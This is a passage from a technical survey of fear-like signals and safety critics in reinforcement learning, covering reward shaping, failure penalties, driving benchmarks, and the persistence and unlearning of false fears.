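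Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns each state a number Φ, its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, the agent gains 3 points for going forward and loses them for going back. It still loses 2 points in total by going forward and back, as it did before the shaping. Ng and colleagues proved that this kind of shaping never changes which policy is best, and that any other kind may change it unless the designer knows more about the environment.

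The proof for potentials adds up the discounted shaping rewards along a path. Each later state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the starting state's potential remains, and that is the same for every policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) adds that the potentials must be bounded and that, if runs can end, the potential of every final state should normally be zero. Steps around a loop may still earn positive shaping rewards, but looping can't give the agent a higher shaping total than other policies receive.

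The fear scores from the ledge could serve as a potential. If Φ is −10 times the score, it equals 0 at position 3, −6 at position 4 and −10 at position 5. Without discounting, the robot loses 10 points moving from 3 to 5 and regains them on the way back. Moving back and forth between 4 and 5 adds no net penalty, so it remains the best policy, with an average of 4.5 points per step.

Intrinsic fear subtracts a penalty on every visit and never gives any of it back. With λ = 10, the penalty for moving between 4 and 5 averages 8, so the robot nets −3.5 points per step. If position 2 also has a score of 0, the best policy is now to move between positions 2 and 3, where the robot earns 2.5 points per step with no penalty. With λ = 1, however, the robot would still average 3.7 points per step between 4 and 5, so it would stay at the edge. The penalty changes the best policy only if it outweighs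 the extra reward the agent can earn in the danger zone.

No potential could move the robot away from the edge. It wouldn't make a fall less attractive either, because the potential returns to zero when the run ends and the robot recovers the 10 points it lost on the way. A potential can, however, help the agent learn sooner. In *Shaping*, Parr (2024) gives the example of a Cart-Pole agent that would otherwise be penalized only for crashing. A potential that falls as the pole tilts lets the agent learn early that tipping is bad, without changing the best policy. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for Q-learning with a table, such shaping has the same effect as adding the potential to the initial Q-values, which experience can then correct.

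If the fear model wrongly scores a harmless place as dangerous, using that score as a potential wastes some exploration but leaves the best policy unchanged, while using it as a penalty keeps the agent away for as long as the error lasts. A designer might accept the penalty's risk for an agent that keeps exploring and forgetting, because the best policy for the original reward may leave no safety margin for random steps. A potential is the safer choice if the agent learns reliably and its reward already reflects the harm.

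### Making failure worse than every safe path

A penalty on every step creates a further problem when the agent can't leave the danger zone. Suppose a gate closes behind the robot and confines it to positions 4 and 5. With λ = 10, each visit to 5 is worth 5 − 10 = −5 points and each visit to 4 is worth 4 − 6 = −2. If the robot is at position 5 and keeps moving back and forth, its discounted total is about −34. A fall ends the run at a total of −10, so the best policy under the penalised reward is to jump.

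The penalty for failing therefore has to be larger than anything the agent could lose by surviving. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, worked out how large it must be when there is no fear penalty along the way. They consider states that are not yet failures but from which no action can prevent one, such as a car that is too fast and too close to a pedestrian to stop. They assume that a failure follows within H steps of entering such a state. The agent could earn the highest possible reward, r_max, during those steps, while a safe path might earn only the lowest, r_min, for ever. Every unsafe action still has a lower value than every safe one if the one-off penalty for failure exceeds

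[(r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max] / (1 − γ)

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the penalty must exceed 10.6. On an unsafe path, the agent can collect at most 9.6 in discounted rewards before it fails. A penalty of 10.6 that arrives ten steps later has a discounted value of 9.6, so any larger penalty outweighs those rewards. If failure can take 100 steps, the required penalty rises to 173, because the agent has longer to collect rewards and discounts the penalty more heavily.

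This result assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same outcome, and that the agent's Q-values are correct. On a slippery ledge, even the best action may lead to a fall, so no penalty can guarantee that the agent won't fall. To make the method practical, Thomas and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the next state, had the agent learn from simulated paths ten steps long, and recalculated the penalty from the rewards observed so far. On four simulated robots, their method earned competitive rewards with fewer failures than several other safe-learning methods. *ROSARL* (2023) also estimates the penalty during learning, from the smallest and largest rewards and value estimates seen so far, so designers don't have to set it by hand.

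### Limiting average fear in a self-driving car

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, combine a continuing fear penalty with a large penalty for failure. Their system, SAGE, predicts what will follow from an action with several neural networks and computes

fear = β × (predicted chance of a safety violation) + (1 − β) × (uncertainty of the prediction)

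where β is a weight between 0 and 1. Intrinsic fear learns danger from the states that preceded past catastrophes. SAGE can also raise its fear signal in a situation that it can't predict well, even if nothing has gone wrong there before. Its measure of uncertainty has a weakness, though. It averages the spread that each network gives for its own forecast and leaves out how far the networks disagree with one another. All of them could be confident and still contradict each other, which usually means that they have seen too little data.

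Lipton and colleagues had to set the fear factor by hand, and used values as far apart as 40 and 0.5. Hu and colleagues instead set a limit on average fear, and the algorithm adjusts λ automatically. Like any limit on an average, this one allows short periods of extreme danger. For example, a car with a fear of 0.05 on 95 steps and 1.0 on another five would satisfy a limit of 0.1, because its average is 0.0975.

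When a violation occurs, SAGE replaces the learning target with a terminal penalty. Hu and colleagues calculate the penalty by adding λ/γ^H to Thomas and colleagues' formula to account for fear. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, H = 10 and λ = 1, the penalty is 11.7. They state that this penalty makes every path that ends in a violation rank below every path that stays safe.

Their derivation does not fully establish this, because it subtracts the fear penalty once from each path, whereas the learning target subtracts it at every step. For example, a safe path with a reward of 0 and a fear of 0.2 at each step has a discounted total of −19.8, which is worse than the −11.7 for an immediate violation. The robot behind the gate has the same problem. Dividing the added term by 1 − γ would restore the guarantee under the same assumptions, and would raise the penalty in this example to about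 121. This gap in the derivation may rarely matter on ordinary roads, where fear subsides once a hazard has passed.

SAGE also hands control to an expert when fear crosses a threshold. The expert may be a person, a set of rules or a separately trained policy. The threshold drops in unfamiliar situations, which the system detects from errors in its recent predictions. The agent later imitates the expert's actions, giving more weight to those it estimates are better than its own.

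Hu and colleagues tested SAGE on traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo. They also made adversarial versions in which other vehicles drove more dangerously, for example by cutting in suddenly. The figures below are percentages for 100 scenes that the agents had not trained on, averaged over five training runs. SAC is a standard learning algorithm without a fear signal, and FNI-RL is an earlier driving method that also penalises fear.

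| Method | Success, normal | Collisions, normal | Success, adversarial | Collisions, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 71.0 | 21.2 | 46.8 | 43.8 |
| FNI-RL | 83.8 | 12.4 | 63.8 | 29.0 |
| SAGE | 88.4 | 8.8 | 79.6 | 13.2 |

SAGE achieved this while moving almost as fast as SAC, averaging 7.9 metres per second in the adversarial scenes compared with SAC's 8.4. It still collided in about one in eight of those scenes.

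It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the fear penalty. FNI-RL had no expert to take over and still had far fewer collisions than SAC, which suggests that penalising fear helps, although FNI-RL also differs from SAC in other ways. SAGE had both the penalty and the expert. Hu and colleagues did not test a version with takeovers but no fear penalty. In another experiment, they switched the agents to a new route after 1,000 training runs. SAGE recovered faster than SAC and FNI-RL, but its expert was a policy already trained on the new route, and the other two had no such help.

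The researchers also tested the methods on a small wheeled robot in four indoor courses, with 20 trials per method on each course. SAGE reached the goal in all 80 trials and SAC in 47. HG-DAgger, which learns from a human expert's corrections and has no fear penalty, succeeded in 70, so expert guidance alone can account for much of the gain over SAC. Even after 80 successes, SAGE's true failure rate could be as high as about 4%. Hu and colleagues warn that the fear signal may be wrong when sensors fail or a situation is highly unusual, and they don't present SAGE as a guarantee of safety.

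A fear penalty also depends on what information the detector uses. Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-SAD*, object that FNI-RL computes fear from the current state alone, without estimating what an action will lead to. A car driving straight ahead may then get the same fear score whether the vehicle beside it is about to turn or continue straight. Their own system predicts how the surrounding traffic will move and derives fear from those predictions. In routine driving, the policy must keep fear low. When fear is high, a second policy takes over and fear limits which actions the car may take. Rong and colleagues report a higher success rate and faster recovery from collisions than existing methods.

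## How an agent acquires fear, over-extends it and fails to lose it

The fear model in intrinsic fear learns nothing until the agent has had a catastrophe, which a real robot may not survive. People can often learn fear without a catastrophe. A child may come to fear a hot stove because a parent warns them about it, and a driver's pulse can change before the car hits anything. Researchers have built fear signals from warnings and bodily responses like these, and have also tried to make agents learn more from each bad experience. The resulting fears can spread to harmless situations, and an agent that avoids those situations may never learn that they are safe.

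### Learning danger from examples

Sanchez and colleagues tested their amygdala-inspired reward in Sidewalk, a simulated street that the agent sees in first person. The agent must walk along the pavement to a goal. If it steps into the road, the run ends without a penalty, so a standard learning algorithm gets no sign that anything went wrong.

The researchers supplied the missing information as 38 short examples of danger, each three steps long, in which a demonstrator approaches the road. Another 38 examples show movement in other directions. A memory network trains on these examples before the agent starts to learn. It then checks the agent's experience at every step:

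1. It converts the last three camera images into a list of numbers, called an encoding.
2. It compares this encoding with those in its memory and retrieves a blend that gives most weight to the closest matches.
3. From the encoding and the blend, it calculates the probability p that the agent is repeating a dangerous example.

The algorithm subtracts p × v from the agent's reward only if p exceeds a threshold, where v is the severity the designers assigned to the danger. With three images instead of one, the network can distinguish walking towards the road from standing near it.

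Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Vicarious Conditioning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar experiment with only 26 examples. The table gives the average number of steps agents survived in each study, over five training runs per setting. In the 2025 study, a run could last at most 150 steps.

| Agent | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| No fear signal | 115 | 117 |
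| Penalty without a threshold | 61 | 44 |
| Threshold 0.25 | 129 | 126 |
| Threshold 0.60 | 135 | 142 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 108 | 134 |

A moderate threshold clearly helped the agents stay alive, but they did not learn the task. Their average reward for reaching the goal stayed at or near zero in every row, compared with 0.77 for an earlier method that started from a known good policy.

An older design from the same laboratory, a penalty without a threshold, did serious harm. It subtracts at least a little reward at every step, so the agent gains by dying sooner, like the robot trapped behind the gate.

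In the 2026 study, examples of danger also suited some tasks better than others. In a racing game where touching the grass ended the run, agents without a fear signal lasted 33 steps. Examples of driving off the road reduced this to between 18 and 25, depending on the threshold. Examples of driving in the middle of the lane, which earned a bonus instead of a penalty, raised it to as many as 88. A car on a narrow track is always close to the edge, so a fear of edges does little to guide its steering.

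### A reward trained on drivers' pulses

When a person is startled or afraid, blood moves away from the fingers and the pulse at the fingertip weakens. McDuff and Kapoor used this reaction as a source of fear in *Visceral Machines* (2018). Four experienced drivers each steered a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes with a pulse sensor on one finger. McDuff and Kapoor then trained a neural network to predict the strength of the pulse, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the view through the windscreen. The predicted strength fell near walls and in tight turns, even when no collision followed.

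A DQN then learned to drive the maze with the reward

w × (task reward) + (1 − w) × (predicted pulse strength)

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. The task reward was for speed, distance or reaching a goal, and a collision ended the run with a reward of −10. McDuff and Kapoor averaged ten training runs for each setting. Agents with a mixed reward learned faster than a plain DQN and generally avoided collisions for longer. The best results came with w at around 0.25, so that most of the weight was on the pulse. When w was too low, the car stayed safe by hardly moving.

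This reward is positive at every step, so it encourages the agent to prolong the run, whereas the Sidewalk penalty without a threshold encouraged it to end the run. Part of the improvement might therefore come from the agent simply receiving a steady bonus for staying alive. McDuff and Kapoor partly addressed this by testing a bonus that grew with the distance to the nearest wall, and the pulse network did better. They suggest that the network also responded to other dangers, such as turning too fast.

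The main results used the network trained on the first driver. This network had the largest prediction error of the four, but the others gave similar results. A weaker pulse also reflects arousal in general, not only danger, so a driver who enjoys speed could make a safe stretch look frightening. A hazard could look safe if the driver fails to notice it.

In another experiment, the pulse supplied the whole reward in the first run, a tenth of it in the tenth run and a hundredth in the hundredth. Runs lasted longer than when the pulse's share was fixed. The agent learned caution before it learned speed, and the penalty for collisions remained after the pulse's share had shrunk. *Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning* (2019) also encourages exploration, using a reward trained on people's spontaneous smiles.

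### Rehearsing bad experiences

Another approach is to make the agent learn more from the disasters it experiences. *Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared eight thirsty mice with learning agents. The mice had to cross a hexagonal arena to reach water while a robot predator chased them and blew air at them if it came close. In a simulated copy of the arena, an agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 if the predator caught it.

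The mice succeeded on 86% of runs and the agent on about 80%, but they behaved very differently. Most of the mice's paths followed the walls, and the mice often waited near the entrance. The agent went straight across and never waited.

A small calculation shows why an agent might do this. Suppose the predator catches the agent on 2% of direct crossings, which take 7 steps, and on 1% of detours, which take 14. With the study's discount factor of 0.995, and with all rewards arriving at the end, the direct route is worth 0.927 and the detour 0.914, because the seven extra steps lower the detour's value by more than halving the risk raises it.

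Han and colleagues' remedy, the Trauma-Inspired Safety Buffer, is a modified replay buffer that fixes the share of bad experiences in each training batch and multiplies their negative rewards by 200. A share of 50% worked best in tests of 5,000 steps with five random seeds. The longer experiments relied mainly on the multiplier, so the 50% result applies only to early learning in this one arena. It may not hold elsewhere, since Lipton and colleagues had found no benefit from replaying catastrophes more often in Cart-Pole.

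Besides refreshing the agent's memory, the multiplier changes which action is best. In the calculation above, a loss of 200 makes the direct route worth −2.9 and the detour −0.9, so the detour is now better than the direct route, but staying at the entrance is worth 0, which is better than either. A multiplier that large could stop an agent from attempting the task unless the agent can keep the chance of capture below about 0.5%.

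The buffer led to more varied paths and more wall-following, but not to waiting. Han and colleagues then added a penalty for states where the agent's Q-values varied widely between actions, as they did when the predator approached. With both changes, the overlap between the places that agents and mice visited rose from 20.9% to 86.1%. The agents waited on 32% of runs, compared with 28% for the mice. An agent could match mice on these measures without escaping more often. The training was also unstable, and cautious behaviour appeared only under particular settings.

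The researchers also had a ChatGPT model steer the simulated mouse in a few trials. The model described itself as "moving cautiously" but entered the arena without any apparent strategy, much as the standard agent did. It had no fear signal in the sense used here, because the caution it expressed did not change how it entered.

### When fear spreads too far

Over-extension occurs when a fear signal responds to situations that only resemble the original danger. In the Sidewalk experiments, it depends on the threshold, the probability of danger above which the agent receives a penalty. The memory network divides its probability between "dangerous" and "safe", so at a threshold of 0.25 the agent can receive a penalty for a movement that the network rates as almost three times as likely to be safe as dangerous. At 0.95, only close copies of the dangerous examples trigger the penalty.

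Sanchez and colleagues compare the low threshold with generalised anxiety disorder, in which, on one theory, people store irrelevant features of a threat and so feel constantly at risk. In one run at 0.25, the agent headed for a spot with no penalty and avoided everything that looked like danger. The researchers expected agents with the low threshold to live longest and reach the goal least often. However, agents with a threshold of 0.60 survived longest in both studies, and in the 2025 study they also reached the goal less often than those at 0.25. The comparison with anxiety therefore rests more on behaviour in individual runs than on the averages.

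The 2026 paper attributes the weaker result at 0.25 to the penalty being applied too rarely. This seems backwards, since any score above 0.60 is also above 0.25. More likely, the agent received penalties for so many harmless steps that it had trouble telling which ones mattered.

Fear can also spread from an event to the places around it. *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) describes an agent that searches for food on a ten-by-ten grid. It can see all the food but can't tell which is poisonous. After eating poisonous food, it leaves a trail of bad memories on the map. Its planner then adds these memories to the number of moves in each route and chooses the route with the lowest total.

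In one run, the agent walked five moves to a food cell although another was four moves away. Bad memories added 2.76 to the longer route's five moves, for a total of 7.76. The shorter route had stronger bad memories, and the same weighting would have brought its total to about 8.04. In another run, the agent took twelve moves where ten would have been enough. Howard calls this a phobia.

These two illustrative runs, both with small detours, show that such avoidance can happen but not how often. The fear was still misplaced. In this simulation, food disappears once eaten and new food appears at a random location, so an old memory is a poor guide to where poison is now. The behaviour would also be easy to miss, because the agent moves decisively and still reaches food.

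### Why a false fear can last

An agent that wrongly treats a place as dangerous stays away and gathers no evidence that could correct the mistake, whereas it would discover the opposite mistake by going there.

Meacham and Bergstrom (2016), in *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience*, showed that this can happen even to a perfect learner. In their model, a fox finds a series of burrows and decides whether to dig up each one. It gains 1 point if it digs up a rabbit and loses 1 if it digs up a badger. Badgers occupy a quarter of the burrows in a good environment and three-quarters in a bad one. The fox initially considers the two environments equally likely.

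Each badger triples the odds that the environment is bad, and each rabbit divides them by three. After one badger, the fox puts the chance of a bad environment at 75%. Another dig has an expected payoff of −0.25, but the best strategy is still to dig, because finding a rabbit would give the fox useful information. When the fox has found two more badgers than rabbits, the chance reaches 90% and the fox should stop digging, after which it learns nothing more.

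In a good environment, the chance of ever falling two badgers behind is (1/3)², or one in nine. This matches the simulation, in which 11.1% of foxes in good environments wrongly believed after 20 burrows that they were probably in a bad one. Only 0.2% of foxes in bad environments made the opposite mistake. A more optimistic rule would help some of the wrongly pessimistic foxes but lower the average payoff.

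Ordinary Q-learning can make an agent keep avoiding a safe option after a single false alarm. Suppose a delivery robot chooses on each trip between a short corridor worth 10 points and a long one worth 5. Its estimates start at these values, and each trip moves the estimate for the chosen corridor halfway to the new target. On the first trip, a reflection on the floor of the short corridor triggers a false alarm with a penalty of 30. The target is 10 − 30 = −20, so the estimate falls from 10 to −5. The robot now always takes the long corridor, so it never updates its estimate for the short one. Even if the reflection disappears, the robot earns 5 points less than it could on every later trip.

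Random exploration would eventually correct the mistake. If the robot chooses at random on 2% of trips, it enters the short corridor about once in 100 trips. One harmless visit raises the estimate to 2.5 and a second raises it to 6.25, which is enough for the robot to prefer the short corridor again. This takes 200 trips on average, during which the robot loses about 1,000 points. A robot that has stopped exploring, as many do once they are in use, would never correct the mistake.

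Exploration doesn't help if the reflection stays, because every visit brings another penalty. The detector itself has to learn that nothing bad followed the visit. Intrinsic fear adds new examples only after a catastrophe, so a successful run through a wrongly feared place doesn't correct the fear. In the Sidewalk studies, the memory network stops learning before the agent starts learning, and the 2026 paper acknowledges that the network's fears persist even if the environment contradicts them.

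Animals can also keep avoiding a danger that no longer exists. *Avoidance learning*, a review of the theory, describes an experiment by Solomon and colleagues in which dogs learned to jump over a barrier when a buzzer warned of a shock. The experimenters then switched off the shock device for good and kept sounding the buzzer. Repeating a warning without the shock usually reduces fear, but the dogs continued to jump long afterwards.

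*Measuring maladaptive avoidance* gives two possible reasons for such persistence. An animal that keeps avoiding has fewer chances to learn that the warning is now harmless, or avoidance may have become a habit that continues after the fear has gone. In the delivery robot, the first corresponds to a detector that can be wrong, and the second to a Q-value for the short corridor that can stay at −5 even after an engineer has repaired the detector.

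Avoidance that takes little effort may last especially long. *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans* gives the example of carrying anxiety pills, a precaution that therapists can easily overlook. But avoidance can fade in animals. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* describes rodents that kept avoiding for many trials without shocks but had largely stopped after 270. The robot's estimate doesn't fade on its own, because it is a number in a table that stays the same until something updates it.

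### When many false alarms are worthwhile

Avoiding a place that turns out to be harmless is not always a mistake. Nesse's smoke detector principle includes a simple rule for when to respond. Suppose a response costs C and completely prevents a loss of L. If p is the chance of harm, not responding loses p × L on average, so the agent should respond whenever

p > C / L

The robot loses 5 points by detouring through the long corridor. If it would lose 1,000 by falling into a hole in the short corridor, the threshold for taking the detour is a 0.5% chance of a hole (5 ÷ 1,000). With a hole on 1% of trips, the robot would lose an average of 10 points per trip in the short corridor, twice as many as on the detour. It should then always take the long corridor, although 99 out of 100 detours would be unnecessary. With a hole on 0.1% of trips, the average loss would be only 1 point, and the robot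 should use the short corridor.

When the probability of danger is exactly 0.5%, 199 out of 200 responses are false alarms. The overall share of false alarms is lower because the agent also responds to stronger signs, which more often indicate real danger.

The rule is correct only if the response always works and the estimate of p is accurate. If the detour prevented only half of the falls, the threshold would double to 1%. Some danger critics are designed to overestimate risk, and if one did so by a factor of ten, the robot would take the detour whenever the true chance of a fall exceeded 0.05%.

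By this rule, an agent is too fearful if it keeps responding when the true chance of harm is below C/L. Meacham and Bergstrom add that the smoke detector principle can't fully explain anxiety disorders, because it accounts for frequent false alarms in everyone but not for the minority who become trapped in avoidance. The principle also leaves out the information an agent misses each time it avoids something. In the fox's case, getting that information was worth an expected loss of 0.25 points, so C should be larger for an agent that is still learning.

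### Unlearning a false fear

Howard suggests "therapeutic" re-testing of options that an agent has learned to avoid. He also proposes lowering a penalty when repeated contact doesn't produce the predicted harm. The second remedy depends on the first, because a phobic agent avoids contact with what it fears.

*Persistent active avoidance correlates with activity in prelimbic cortex and ventral striatum* studied rats that had learned to step onto a safe platform when a tone warned of a shock. The experimenters removed the platform and played the tone without shocks until each rat largely stopped reacting, which took three sessions for 45% of the rats, four for 23% and five for the rest. They then returned the platform to see whether the rats would still use it. For a robot, the equivalent is to close the long corridor, supervise trips through the short one until the fear signal falls, and then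 check which corridor the robot chooses when both are open. The final check matters because the avoidance may outlast the fear, as with Solomon's dogs.

In *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats*, rats that had learned to avoid shocks lost their fear about as well as a comparison group. But longer avoidance training may make fear harder to lose. *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model* compared rats trained for 8 days with rats trained for 20. After four days of tones without shocks, with a barrier in front of the platform, the 20-day group still froze more. An artificial agent need not share this weakness, although its estimate may need more corrections if it has received many penalties.

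The main risk of re-exposure is that the fear may be justified. A few safe visits are weak evidence when the threshold is low. After ten harmless trips through the short corridor, the chance of a fall on each trip could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 0.5% takes about 600 harmless trips. If the true chance were 0.5%, that many trips would include three falls on average, with a penalty of 1,000 points each. Designers can reduce the harm by testing in a simulator, driving slowly or having a person ready to stop the robot. However, a corridor that is safe at walking pace under supervision may not be safe at full speed. Sometimes it is better to send someone to inspect the floor.

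Letting the fear fade on a schedule, as McDuff and Kapoor did, requires no such visits, but the signal then fades for real dangers as well as false ones. Their car could still learn from the penalty for collisions, whereas a Sidewalk agent would have nothing left to warn it about the road.

Designers can also let many agents pool their experience, which the fox could not do. If a hundred foxes in a good environment shared what they found, the lucky majority would correct the few that had met too many badgers. The robots should share what happened on each trip, not just the resulting penalties. Otherwise one reflection on the floor could make the whole fleet abandon the short corridor, and no robot would go back and discover the mistake.

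## Estimating the chance of future failure with a danger critic

A danger critic, which most researchers call a safety critic, estimates the discounted chance of future failure for a state and an action. It learns much like Q-learning, by comparing its estimate at each step with its estimate at the next. Unlike intrinsic fear, it does not need a fixed window of danger labels.

### Passing risk backwards through time

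Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train their critic with the equation

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ_risk × E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

Here s is the current state, a is the action, and c is 1 if s is a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The risk discount, γ_risk, lies between 0 and 1 and is separate from the discount for rewards. The next state is s′, and a′ is the action the agent's policy takes there. E is the average over everything that could happen next under that policy. This is a Bellman equation, which means it defines a value in terms of the value one step later. The score is 1 in a catastrophe, where the run ends, and in any other state it is the average score at the next step multiplied by γ_risk.

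Suppose failure is certain in three steps. The scores then depend only on the discount:

| Steps before failure | Score with γ_risk = 0.9 | Score with γ_risk = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

With a discount of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.75, the alarm goes off when the score reaches 0.81, two steps before the failure. With a discount of 0.5, the same threshold gives no warning, because the score never exceeds 0.5 before the failure. The designers would have to lower the threshold to about 0.2 to restore the two-step warning.

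A critic can combine information from separate runs, which a fear model can't do. Suppose the robot on the ledge walks from position 4 to position 5 and returns safely, and on another run it starts at position 5 and falls. The critic learns from the second run that position 5 is risky, then uses the first run to raise its risk estimate for position 4. Intrinsic fear would not learn of any risk at position 4, because that position never came before a fall in the same run. The critic also scores actions separately, so it can rate the outward step at position 5 as too risky and still allow the inward one.

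However, a critic may need many updates before its estimates for earlier states reflect the risk, whereas a fear model can label several of those states after a single failure. Errors also spread to earlier states, so if the estimate for position 5 is wrong, the estimate for position 4 will be wrong too.

### Choosing the discount and the threshold

A critic's score combines how likely a failure is with how soon it would come. At a discount of 0.9, a score of 0.729 could mean certain failure in three steps or an 81% chance of failure on the next step. Thananjeyan and colleagues point out that a discount of 1 would remove the ambiguity, since the score would be the probability of ever failing. But in an endless run, an agent with a 0.1% chance of failure on every step will eventually fail, so its score would be 1 everywhere. With a discount of 0.9, its score is about 0.009.

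*Recovery RL* illustrates the compromise with plots of its trained critics. A higher discount made the score rise more gradually on the way to an obstacle, which allows earlier detection. When the discount was too high, risk spread over so much of the map that safe and unsafe states were hard to tell apart. The researchers tuned the discount and threshold for each task, from a discount of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.15 in a maze to 0.85 and 0.25 for a robot arm working around a moving obstacle. For a failure that is certain to happen, the alarm goes off two steps ahead with the maze settings and eight steps ahead with the robot arm settings. Uncertain failures get less warning. At a discount of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3, the alarm goes off five steps before a certain failure but only two steps before one with a 50% chance of happening.

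In Recovery RL, an alarm switches control to a recovery policy. Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded how often that policy was already in control when a violation happened, which helps to distinguish missed dangers from alarms that didn't prevent the harm. In one version of the method, the alarm was on for 95% of violations when a simulated arm had to lift a block without toppling others, 83% in the maze, and 55% when a second arm moved through the workspace. It was on for none of the violations on a real surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, so the critic was the weak point on the only physical task in this comparison. The high figures don't prove that the other critics were good, because they include alarms that came too late to help.

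### Learning danger in one task and using it in another

A critic needs examples of failure before it can learn to predict it. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) proposes collecting these examples where failures do little harm, such as in a simulator or while a robot moves slowly, and then reusing the critic on a harder task. The method is called Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning (SQRL).

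During pre-training, the agent learns an easy version of the task and the critic learns from its failures. The agent deliberately favours actions that score just below the threshold, because these give the most information about where safety ends. On the new task, the agent proceeds as follows at each step:

1. It draws several candidate actions from its policy.
2. It discards those that score above the threshold.
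3. It chooses among the rest, favouring the actions its policy prefers. If none are left, it takes the candidate with the lowest score.

Training on the new task also penalises the policy for proposing risky actions, so that it depends less on the filter over time.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL in three simulations. In the first, an agent with unsteady movements could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a long way round. In the second, a four-legged robot called Minitaur learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then had to reach 0.4. In the third, a robotic hand learned to rotate a cube by 90 degrees and then had to rotate it 50% further without dropping it. They compared SQRL with the standard algorithm SAC and four earlier methods for avoiding risk, all with the same pre-training.

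On the new tasks, the SQRL agent fell into the lava on 1% of runs. Minitaur fell about 5% of the time with SQRL and about three times as often with SAC. SQRL dropped the cube least often, but SAC performed the task better. A lower threshold made the agent more cautious. At 0.05 it walked around the lava, and at 0.2 it took the bridge. These rates exclude failures during pre-training, which lasted 500,000 steps for Minitaur, so the method moves many failures to a safer setting rather than preventing them.

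Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that every policy during training on the new task keeps its discounted chance of failure below the threshold. The proof assumes that the critic is exactly right, that pre-training covered every state and action the agent will meet, and that a safe action always exists. It also assumes that any action that can cause a failure does so with a probability above the threshold, which rules out small risks. Small risks matter because the guarantee limits only the discounted chance of failure. With the paper's default discount of 0.7 and threshold of 0.1, a robot that falls on 4.7% of its steps would stay below the threshold, yet it would almost certainly fall during a 500-step run. The researchers say they did not rely on these assumptions in their experiments.

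### Pushing the estimate upwards

If a danger critic's score is too low, it may miss a real danger, which is usually worse than the false alarm that too high a score can cause. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) notes that ordinary Q-values can all be wrong as long as they rank the actions correctly, but a danger critic's scores have to be right in absolute terms because the agent compares them with a fixed limit. Filtering makes underestimates worse, since an agent that looks for actions with low scores will tend to find the ones the critic has underestimated.

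Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, therefore trained a critic to overestimate risk. It minimises

α × (average score of recorded actions − average score of the current policy's actions) + ½ × (average squared error in the Bellman equation)

The first part lowers the scores of actions that are common in the data and raises the scores of actions that the current policy favours. For a critic stored as a table, the minimum lies at

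score = Bellman target + α × (π/β − 1)

where π is the probability that the current policy takes the action and β is the action's share of the data for that state. Suppose 10% of the recorded steps from position 5 went outward and the updated policy would go outward 12% of the time. With α = 0.5, the value in the paper, the outward step's score rises by 0.1 and the inward step's falls by 0.01. The method therefore overestimates risk on average over the policy's choices, but not for every action. The increase is largest where the policy has started to favour something that it has rarely tried.

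The agent redraws its action up to 100 times until one scores below the threshold. If none does, it takes the action with the lowest score. The threshold falls as the recent failure rate approaches the permitted rate. If the limit is 3% of runs and the agent has not failed recently, the threshold is 0.0003. Once failures exceed 3%, the threshold is negative, so no action qualifies and the agent always takes the lowest-scoring one.

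Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested their method on five simulated tasks. A point-like agent and a car had to avoid traps, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it in one task and without leaving a marked area in another, and a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. They compared their method with an unconstrained algorithm, the same algorithm with a penalty of 10 for failure, constrained policy optimisation, and a group of 20 critics without the upward push. Their method reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better task rewards. Each result averages only four training runs.

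It is less clear that the upward push caused the improvement. The method did better than the 20 ordinary critics, which is evidence that the push helped. But Bharadhwaj and colleagues found nearly the same performance with α at 0.05, 0.5 and 5, which is surprising if the size of the push matters.

The agents still failed quite often early in training, even when the permitted failure rate was zero, because a new critic has not yet learned to predict failure. Failures dropped below the chosen limits after about 500 runs. In the car task, starting with 1,000 steps that people had marked as safe or unsafe reduced failures considerably.

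The paper proves an upper limit on the chance of failure after each policy update, but the limit is of little use at the settings in the experiments. In the worst case the proof allows, the critic would have to overestimate risk by about 28 to keep the chance of failure within the permitted rate, but its scores cannot exceed 1.

### The estimate depends on the policy

The Bellman equation includes the agent's next action, so a critic estimates the danger of a state for a particular policy. For example, with a discount of 0.9, a step from position 4 to position 5 on the ledge scores 0.57 if the robot moves at random. The step scores 0.17 if the robot moves back and forth between those positions and acts at random on a tenth of its steps, and 0 if it never steps outward from position 5. With a threshold of 0.3, only the critic trained on random movement would raise an alarm.

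Srinivasan and colleagues wanted scores for the filtered policy, since data from reckless early behaviour would make even careful actions look dangerous. But a new critic rejected almost every action, so they computed its targets with next actions from the unfiltered policy. Thananjeyan and colleagues trained on the combined behaviour of the task and recovery policies, so their scores reflect the possibility of rescue and would be too low if someone later removed the recovery policy.

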